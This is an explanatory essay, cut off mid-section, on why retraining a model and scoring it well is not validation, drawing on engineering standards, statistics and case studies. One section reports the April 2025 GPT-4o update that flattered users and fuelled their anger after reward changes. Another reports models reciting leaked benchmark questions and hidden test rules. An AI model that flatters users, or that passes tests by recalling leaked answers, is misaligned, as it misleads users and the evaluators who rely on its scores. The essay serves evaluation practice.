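# Why improving a model through training is not evidence that it has been validated

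## What do verification and validation mean, and how does training differ?

Engineers use verification and validation to establish that a system, such as an aircraft, a medical device or a piece of software, is fit to use. Verification checks the system against its written requirements. Validation checks that the system and its requirements are right for the intended use in its real setting. Training, by contrast, is a way of building a system. A developer trains a machine-learning model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve a numerical score.

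Public statements about safety often treat improving a model and validating it as the same thing. A model fails, the developer retrains it and reports that the new version fails less often, and many listeners conclude that the model is safe. How far that conclusion is justified depends on what retraining can show, and judging that requires exact definitions of training, verification and validation.

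### Two kinds of checking

The main reference for developing large systems is standard 15288, published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. The current edition, *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2023), describes implementation, verification and validation as separate processes, each in its own clause. It defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need along with its constraints and conditions.

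*System Verification*, an article by Snoderly and Faisandier in the online systems engineering guide SEBoK, defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". In the steps it describes, an engineer first chooses the element to check and a reference that fixes the expected result. Only then does the engineer carry out the check, compare the actual result with the expected one, and deduce how correct the element is.

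The definition of validation starts with the same words, but in Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, the evidence has to concern the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". A note adds that the purpose is confidence in the system in its operational environment. Under IEEE's standard 1012-2024 (IEEE, 2025), verification and validation determine whether the products of a development activity conform to that activity's requirements, and whether the product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. The standard lists analysis, evaluation, review, inspection, assessment and testing as ways to determine this.

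Most engineers remember the distinction as a pair of questions, which the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits to the software engineer Barry Boehm, writing in 1984. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?" Boehm's formal definition of validation in 1984 was narrower. *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of lecture slides from UC Irvine, reproduces it as evaluating finished software for compliance with the software requirements. The broader sense in the IEC and IEEE texts, which includes intended use, is the one that matters here.

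An example in the same slides shows why, though it serves another purpose there. In a sample table of requirements for a train, one line requires the doors to open when the train is stopped, and the success criterion is that they open once ground speed equals zero. A controller that opens the doors at every standstill passes verification, even though it opens them when the train halts in a tunnel between stations. The requirement is wrong for a railway, and only validation would reveal that.

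Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, had already argued that engineers are responsible for helping to find an appropriate specification, as well as for turning any given specification into a correct program. In one of the paper's cases, the developers of an order-processing system used exemplary structured programming but thought too little about what the whole system should do. The system was more error-prone and frustrating than the clumsy manual procedure it replaced.

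In many industries, engineers gather the results of such checks into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The more general term is assurance case. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, an older edition of the standard on assurance cases, lists the parts as a top-level claim about a property of the system, a systematic argument for that claim, and the evidence and explicit assumptions that underlie the argument. The standard sets requirements for the structure but not for the quality of the contents, so a document can conform to it and still contain a poor argument.

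### What training does

The most familiar form of training is supervised learning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a US expert committee, describes it as training on examples that each come with a known answer, or label, such as an image labeled "pedestrian". Training a neural network this way repeats the following steps.

1. The model takes a batch of examples and produces an answer for each.
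2. A formula turns the gap between answers and labels into a number, the loss. One common formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.3 for "pedestrian" then costs 1.20, and a probability of 0.6 costs 0.51.
3. The training program works out, for each parameter, how the loss would respond to a small change, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it: new value = old value − step size × slope.
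4. The program takes the next batch and repeats, often many thousands of times, until the developer stops it.

The training loss is the average of these errors over the training examples. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of labels, and the program changes the parameters to increase the reward the model receives. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on narrower data, uses the same kind of loop. So does retraining after a failure, usually with examples of the failure added to the training data.

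Each training pass is a bit like a tiny verification, since it compares an output with an expected result. But an engineer who verifies a component records whether it complies and leaves it unchanged, while a training program uses the discrepancy to change the model. Training therefore produces a new model, and nobody has yet recorded whether it meets any requirement, so in the terms of 15288, training belongs with implementation.

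ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the introductory part of the current assurance standard, distinguishes "achieving the claim" from "showing the achievement of the claim". Training may well make a model safe, but if nobody has checked the model, nobody can say that it is safe.

Modern software teams alternate between building and checking, and the standards allow for this. The National Academies committee describes both the older V-model, which runs from requirements through design to testing and deployment, and newer iterative methods, in which development and deployment continuously inform each other. Similarly, 15288 permits its processes to run iteratively and concurrently. But however often a team alternates between training and checking, each check applies only to the version the team checked.

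The machine learning term "validation set" can be misleading. Developers commonly split their data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They train several candidate models with different settings, score each on the validation set, and keep the best. They may also use the validation score to decide when to stop training. The validation set is therefore a development tool that helps determine the final model, and using it is not validation in the engineering sense.

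Selecting the candidate with the best validation score also tends to make its performance look better than it is. Suppose twenty candidates all have a true error rate of 10%, and the developer scores each on 1,000 validation examples. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If the candidates' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the twenty will typically show an error rate of about 8.2%. The developer keeps that one and reports a gain, although it is no better than the other nineteen. Real candidates tend to make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect. Developers keep the held-out test set away from both training and selection to avoid this problem, but a good score on it still only measures performance on that data, which may differ from performance in the intended use.

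A safety claim needs independent evidence, meaning evidence that did not shape the model and that could have counted against the claim. The validation score does not qualify because it helped shape the model. A demonstration does not qualify either if a dangerous model would also have passed it.

### From "better" to "safe"

When a model fails and its developer retrains it, the model may do better and still be unsafe. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that the model is safe.

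Calling a model "better" compares it with its predecessor, whereas a safety requirement compares it with a limit. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 alternatively defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The National Academies committee likewise treats a system as safe once its risk is below the level that society accepts for that use. Suppose a system may fail at most once in 1,000,000 uses. The old model failed once in 10,000 uses, and the retrained one fails once in 20,000. Retraining has halved the failure rate, but the new model still fails 50 times as often as the limit allows. Getting under the limit would take six more halvings, and the first halving does not guarantee that they will follow.

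The comparison can also mislead when a model gets worse. A model that goes from one failure in 10,000,000 uses to one in 5,000,000 fails twice as often but is still well within the same limit. A developer who reports only whether a model has improved therefore leaves out whether it meets the requirement.

A failure rate also measures only part of risk, which the committee defines as depending on both the severity and the frequency of harm. Suppose 90 of the old model's 100 failures per million uses were minor and 10 were grave, and retraining removed 50 of the minor ones. The failure rate would halve, but there would still be 10 grave failures per million uses.

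Training also cannot set the limit on tolerable risk. The committee describes this as a joint decision for engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and notes that the limit varies with context. The same aircraft, for example, has one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military service. The training loop contains no quantity that corresponds to this decision unless someone adds one.

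A training score is usually a measurable proxy for the property that matters. For a car's pedestrian detector, the requirement concerns people the car must not hit, while the loss is an average over labelled images. That average can fall because the model has become more confident about ordinary daylight scenes, even if it misses people in dark clothing at night as often as before. The danger of mistaking a better score for a met requirement is greatest when nobody has written a testable requirement, because the training score then tends to become the requirement by default. Boehm quotes a 1961 warning that no one can demonstrate conformance to specifications such as "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it", and "The model shall behave safely" has the same defect.

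After a failure, developers naturally add the cases that went wrong to the training data, retrain the model, and run the same cases again. The model now passes them, but the rerun cannot show whether it learned the general lesson or only those cases. The developers who chose the fix have often also chosen how to measure its success, and they had every reason to keep adjusting until the measure improved.

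Developers can help check their own system, and they are useful because they know where it is likely to break. Snoderly and Faisandier list having designers and verifiers work on each other's teams as good practice, and UK Government's *Verification and validation*, a chapter of official project guidance, recommends involving designers in planning the checks. Some standards also call for organisational independence, but a team can produce independent evidence about its own model if it fixes the pass mark in advance and uses cases that had no part in the training. Rerunning the developer's old test cases adds very little, even if an outside assessor does it.

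A careful before-and-after comparison is still good evidence that the new version beats the old one on the kind of case measured. It is also some evidence that the failure responds to training, and so that more work might remove it. If the old model is already in service and the only choice is between the two, the improvement may be reason enough to switch, provided the new version has not become worse at something else. But the comparison does not show whether either version should be in service.

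For that decision, the weight of an observed improvement depends on how often an unsafe model would also show it. Suppose that, before any retest, a retrained model has a 10% chance of meeting its safety limit. When the cases that once failed are rerun, 90% of models that meet the limit show an improvement, but so do 80% of models that miss it, because the developer trained them all on those cases. Seeing the improvement then raises the chance that the model is safe from 10% to about 11%. If the developer instead used a test that 90% of safe models and only 5% of unsafe ones pass, a pass would raise that chance from 10% to about 67%.

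## What does a lower training loss or a higher reward show?

Developers who say that training improved a model often mean that its training loss fell or its reward rose. Either change shows that the training program worked, because the model now fits the training examples better, or earns more reward, on average. How relevant this is to safety depends on what the average includes.

### What goes into the average

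For n training examples, the average loss is

L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example, ℓ₂ the loss on the second, and so on. With the logarithmic formula described earlier, each loss equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct label. Every example counts equally, however much harm an error on it would cause.

Suppose a pedestrian detector learns from 1,000,000 images, including 100 hazardous cases in which someone steps out from behind a parked van. Retraining lowers the average loss on ordinary cases from 0.20 to 0.15 but raises it on hazardous cases from 0.5 to 2.0.

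| | Number of cases | Loss per case, before | Loss per case, after | Total loss, before | Total loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 199,980 | 149,985 |
| Hazardous | 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50 | 200 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.2000 | 0.1502 | 200,030 | 150,185 |

The average loss falls by about 25%, but the loss on the hazardous cases rises from 0.5 to 2.0, which means the probability the model gives the correct label drops from about 61% to about 14%. If all the hazardous cases are alike and the model has to choose between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", it goes from getting them right to getting them wrong. The total loss on ordinary cases falls by 49,995, so the average would still fall if the loss on each of the 100 hazardous cases rose by almost 500.

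A low average loss does limit how many errors there can be. In a choice between two labels, each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so a total of 150,185 means at most about 217,000 wrong answers. The model could still get 100 hazardous cases wrong within that limit. To guarantee that the model gets every training example right, the average would have to be below about 0.0000007. A large network can sometimes reach that by memorising its training examples, but the guarantee covers only those examples.

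The plain formula also gives the same loss to errors with very different consequences. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30, whether the model is missing a child in the road or mistaking a shadow for one. Developers can correct for this by giving some examples more weight. In the pedestrian example, each hazardous case would have to count more than 333 times as much as an ordinary one before the weighted average got worse. But somebody has to pick out the hazardous cases and decide how much they matter, which is a judgement about tolerable risk. Reporting the loss on hazardous cases separately is simpler, and would have shown that it quadrupled.

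Neither measure shows how a model handles a hazard that is missing from the data. If an event occurs once in 10,000,000 cases, a random sample of 1,000,000 has about a 90% chance of not containing it. Some requirements are also missing because nobody has turned them into labels. Suppose the detector must also alert the driver when dirt covers the camera. If no label records whether the camera is dirty, a model that never gives the alert can have the same loss as one that always does.

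### Equal scores, different models

Even a well-chosen average does not determine which model training produces. Many settings of the parameters can fit the same data about equally well, and chance partly determines which one training reaches. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identified this as a major reason why models that do well in development fail in use. The paper calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models with equally strong scores on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable.

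To test whether they are, the team trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The team then ran a stress test, which checks a model under conditions chosen to expose a particular weakness. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 24 times as large, at 2.4 points.

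Average accuracy fell across the whole group, which shows that the ordinary test was a poor guide to performance on pixelated images. Underspecification refers to the wider spread in the models' scores on those images. Some of the 50 models handled pixelation noticeably better than others, but a developer would have had little basis for choosing between them because their scores on the ordinary test were nearly identical. D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in models that read retinal scans, process language or predict kidney injury from health records. The retinal models had seemed equivalent but performed differently on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The paper recommends stress tests that match the requirements of the application.

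Researchers have since run such tests in several fields, and *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists examples from medical imaging, language and clinical prediction. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) show in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* that the problem persists in current speech recognition models. They fine-tuned the same model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. Every run started from identical parameters, so the seed could affect only things like the order of the examples.

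The six models' word error rates (roughly the percentage of words a model gets wrong) differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. A developer who chose the model with the best held-out audiobook score would have picked the one that did worst on Common Voice.

The seed also affected how evenly the models performed across groups of speakers. A larger, more varied training set of 960 hours reduced this effect but did not remove it, and training on the original data three times instead of once did not reduce it. Six runs are a small sample, and the study covers one family of models in English. Still, Ginjala and colleagues found the same pattern in a version about four times the size, where the spread was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

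Variation between seeds also makes it harder to credit an improvement to the change that a developer made. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, studied this by simulation for medical imaging. The usual formula for the uncertainty in a comparison between two methods shrinks as the test set grows. They added a term for the variation between seeds, which does not shrink:

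total uncertainty² = test-set uncertainty² + seed variation of A² + seed variation of B²

Suppose each method varies by one percentage point between seeds, and the new method scores one point higher than the old. Even with an unlimited test set, the formula gives a chance of about 24% that the new method is no better. In the simulations, the difference had to exceed three points to be confident that the new method was better. Sanchez and colleagues caution that their figure for seed variation comes from datasets of a few hundred cases, so they may overstate the problem for larger datasets.

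A developer who makes a fix, retrains once and gains a point has a model that scored higher on that test, but the gain may come from the random seed rather than the fix. If so, the next retraining could lose it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When developers train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, the reward often combines several signals, which in the simplest case add up like this:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

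Each r rates one quality of a response, and each weight w sets how much that quality counts. If a quality has no r of its own, it can get worse while R rises. Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

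OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, explains how the company makes such updates. OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model.

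The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

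Changes to a reward that each look harmless can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. With all the weight on the main signal, the frank answer scores higher. Moving a fifth of the weight to user ratings leaves it ahead, by 0.72 to 0.58, and a second change of the same size would also be harmless alone. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64, and training then favours flattery.

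Before the launch, OpenAI put the new model through several kinds of checks:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it.
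- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update was the testers' unease, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

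The update broke a requirement that OpenAI had written down in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI's account mentions no reward signal that scored sycophancy directly. The main signal had restrained it, and nobody was measuring whether it still did so after the mix of signals changed. The requirement was therefore missing from both the training signal and the release tests, so good results on either could not show that the model met it.

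The model's success in the A/B tests was not evidence against sycophancy, because the tests measured much the same thing as the new reward. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the tests then counted thumbs-up ratings. A more sycophantic model would tend to do better on such a test.

The expert testers were the remaining check, and accounts differ on how clearly they warned OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on the company's messaging service, Slack, to discuss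 the model's sycophancy before the launch. Four employees said that users in the A/B tests had been more likely to return to the new version daily, and the reporters concluded that such performance metrics outweighed the team's doubts.

In a commentary on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its human testers. OpenAI came to a similar view. In its defence, a feeling that something is off is weak grounds for withholding an update that does well on every measure. The lack of a direct test for sycophancy is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time and, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note, its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

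Restoring the previous version did not show that the sycophancy was fixed either. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but this compares it only with the update it replaced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic.

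### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give expert testers more say, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of each update.

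For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

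The live figures are the stronger evidence because they come from real use. The score on the fixed set is weaker because training can push a measured score away from the quality it is meant to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, accepted that the change was a large improvement in the short term but argued that training against sycophancy may only teach models to hide it better. If both sets of figures came from the same scoring method, neither would reveal hidden sycophancy. OpenAI also did not state what level of sycophancy would be acceptable, so the figures show that the model improved but not that it meets a limit.

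OpenAI has since widened its tests. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes a trial in which the company replayed recent user conversations with a new model before releasing it. *GPT-5.6*, the system card for an August 2026 update, includes tests for emotional reliance and mental health. The card's table of contents has no entry for sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results.

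The same card gives mixed evidence on whether OpenAI keeps its promise to block launches. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to results from live use than to a warning from another check. This time, however, it had used the live trials to test for the harm itself instead of relying on whether users liked the model.

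In April 2025, OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have stopped the GPT-4o update. For a more recent model, the company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use. This evaluation tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

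## When does a held-out test count as independent evidence?

Training loss and reward measure how well a model does on the material it learned from. A score on a held-out test set estimates how well it will do on new cases. That score counts as independent evidence if neither the test cases nor earlier scores on them influenced the model. It is then possible to bound mathematically how far the score is likely to be from the model's true performance, but without that independence the score can be badly wrong.

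### A model fixed before the test

Let p be the model's true error rate, the share of mistakes it would make over the whole population that the test cases come from. The developer fixes the model and then draws n test cases at random. Let X₁ be 1 if the model gets the first case wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and so on. Because nobody used these cases to build the model, each X equals p on average. The test error A is the average of the n results:

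A = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that A is far from p:

P(|A − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

The proof takes three steps.

1. A positive quantity with average M reaches a level L with probability at most M/L. Applied to e^(sn(A − p)), for any positive number s, this means that the chance of A exceeding p by t or more is at most the average of e^(sn(A − p)) divided by e^(snt).
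2. Because the cases are independent, that average is a product of n factors, one per case. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(s²/8), so the chance is at most e^(ns²/8 − snt).
3. Choosing s = 4t makes this as small as possible, which gives e^(−2nt²). The same argument covers test errors that are too low, which doubles the bound.

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives the 95% margin, t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For 10,000 cases, it is about 1.4 percentage points. The margin doesn't depend on the model, so it is the same for a simple rule and a network with billions of parameters. A margin of 1.4 points is far too wide to check a limit of one failure in 1,000,000 uses. Sharper formulas exist for rare errors, but even with those, 10,000 cases are too few to establish a rate that low.

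A developer can also test several models at once if they are all fixed in advance. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one score is off by t or more is at most 1,000 times the chance for a single model. The 95% margin grows from 1.4 points to about 2.3 and applies to whichever candidate the developer picks.

Developers who pick the best score seldom widen the margin in this way, so a test score used to choose a model tends to be too high, just as a validation score does. The effect grows with the number of candidates. With 200 models instead of the earlier twenty, each truly 90% accurate and scored on the same 1,000 cases, the best score will average 92.6% if their errors are independent. That is about 2.75 standard deviations (2.6 points) too high, whereas the best of twenty would average 91.8%. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore recommends keeping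 the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

### Using old scores to design new models

The bias can get much worse when developers design new models in response to the scores. The 2.3-point margin relied on a list of candidates that existed before the test. Once earlier scores influence later models, the list has to include every model the developer might have built after any possible set of scores, and it can become extremely long.

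Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random binary label, so no model could truly be more than 50% accurate. A simulated analyst measured how each attribute correlated with the label and kept those whose correlation had the same sign in both sets and passed a small threshold. The analyst then combined the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set into one classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%.

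Those correlations were all accidental, and by checking them against the held-out set, the analyst kept the ones that also happened to occur there. Each attribute added very little, but 500 of them together added 13 points. The analyst checked 10,000 correlations, but if they had only picked the best of a list fixed in advance, then by Hoeffding's inequality the list would have needed about 10¹⁴⁵ candidates before an error that large became plausible.

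Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout. In the version they call Thresholdout, the analyst never sees the held-out data directly.

1. The analyst sends a question, such as how accurate a new model is, to a program that controls the held-out set.
2. The program works out the answer on both the training set and the held-out set.
3. If the two answers are close, the program returns the one from the training set. The analyst learns only that the held-out data roughly agree.
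4. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out answer with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. These measures hide the influence of any single held-out case, so the analyst cannot gradually fit a model to those cases. When the team repeated the random-label experiment with Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted, and the reported accuracy was correct to within the four-point threshold.

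With a large held-out set, the method can answer an enormous number of questions, but only if few of them expose overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this as a weakness, because the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. The experiment also used less strict settings than the proof requires. The guarantee no longer holds if anyone opens the held-out file directly.

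A simpler precaution is to keep several test sets and retire each one after use. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, suggests that the organisers of a benchmark challenge demote the old test set to a validation set after each round. Safety cases for trained components can apply the same principle by reserving separate data for verification.

### How much harm reuse has done

Researchers have reused popular test sets for years, and the damage has been smaller than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the image sources and the instructions to labellers. They then scored a decade's worth of models on the old and new images.

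Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split the gap into three parts:

total gap = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which tuning models to the old test set inflates their scores on it. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old and new images. The margin of sampling error on the new sets was only about one point, too small to matter.

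To separate the first two, the team compared older models with newer ones. Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If researchers had mainly been tuning to the old images, newer models should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, the ImageNet accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones.

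Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion from 120 competitions on the platform Kaggle. Contestants can repeatedly check their models against a public test set, but a separate set, used only once, decides the final ranking. Comparing results on the two sets showed "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of such contests, describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by these results. Tuning on validation data has a more mixed record. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that further tuning had led to a worse choice of model in about 40% of runs.

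*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives one reason for the mild results, which is that different models make many of the same mistakes. If 200 models overlap so much that they behave like ten independent ones, the expected best score in the earlier example falls from 92.6% to about 91.5%. Another reason is that real developers don't test thousands of meaningless attributes one by one, as Dwork's simulated analyst did.

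A reused test set can still be a fair guide to which of two models is better, but it may not show whether either model stays within a limit on errors. The best CIFAR-10 model in the study kept first place on the new test set, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. A developer who had relied on the old score to show that errors stayed below 2% would have been wrong, even though overfitting did not cause the increase.

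### Duplicates, leakage and contamination

These studies looked at developers who saw their scores on a test set. A test can also lose its independence when its cases, or information about their answers, get into the training data.

Duplicates are the simplest way for a held-out test to lose its independence. A camera in a car records many nearly identical frames per second, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set. Hospital records pose the same problem, because one patient may have several stays. A model can then score well by recognising the street or the patient. Developers can prevent this by splitting the data by drive or by patient.

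Near-duplicates within the test set cause a different problem, because they violate Hoeffding's assumption that cases are independent. If 10,000 test frames come from 100 drives, and the model gets either all the frames of a drive right or all of them wrong, the test has only 100 independent cases. The margin of error is then about 14 percentage points instead of 1.4.

Leakage is the broader term for information that reaches a model during development but would not be available in real use. For example, a model meant to predict an illness might receive a record of the drug that doctors prescribe after diagnosing it. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes leakage as a long-recognised leading cause of errors in machine learning and examines its role in research that bases scientific claims on a model's performance. Rerunning the original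 code on the original data will not expose the error, because the same leaked information will produce the same inflated score.

For language models, the main worry is contamination, in which test questions end up in the training text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Developers may collect the benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Fine-tuning data may include similar questions, and some developers deliberately add test items to raise their scores. Filters that look for exact copies miss paraphrases. New benchmarks help only briefly because, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy them into code repositories, forums and other datasets.

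*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of leaked test questions. The researchers gave four public base models (models not yet fine-tuned for chat or other tasks) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Some went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the input. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced it in full along with its reference answer.

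ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the most leaks. In one case it reproduced four further programming problems in their original order, including a typing error. The researchers recalculated each model's scores with no credit for leaked questions. ERNIE's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which had few leaks, fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

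The recalculated score is a deliberately harsh measure, because it treats every leaked question as wrong even if the model could have solved it unaided. The published figures also make it possible to work out how ERNIE did on the questions that it did not recite:

| Benchmark | Questions leaked | Original score | Score with no credit for leaks | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
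| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the remaining questions, so it may be a capable model. But those questions are not a clean test either, because HumanEval has only six of them and the model may have seen them without being able to recite them word for word. The leak therefore makes the original score nearly useless as evidence of the model's ability, though it doesn't show that the model is bad.

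Signs of the same problem have appeared in models after fine-tuning. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated two recent studies of coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks by themselves. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach but gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from Moonshot AI, to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the benchmark's hidden tests check. When it solved tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

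On a different set of 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or the starting code changed slightly. That drop is weaker evidence than a recited rule that appears nowhere in the instructions, because the changed tasks may be harder, as the new ImageNet images were.

### Clean tests and relevant tests

A test is clean if the model had no contact with its cases, and relevant if the cases, correct answers and scoring method match the intended use. Of these properties, Hoeffding's inequality requires only the first, and its guarantee covers only the population that the test cases come from. If that population differs from the one the model will serve, or if the labels record the wrong thing, a larger test set gives a more precise estimate of something other than the model's performance in its intended use.

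The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much this can matter. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US hospitals, built the model, which regularly gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

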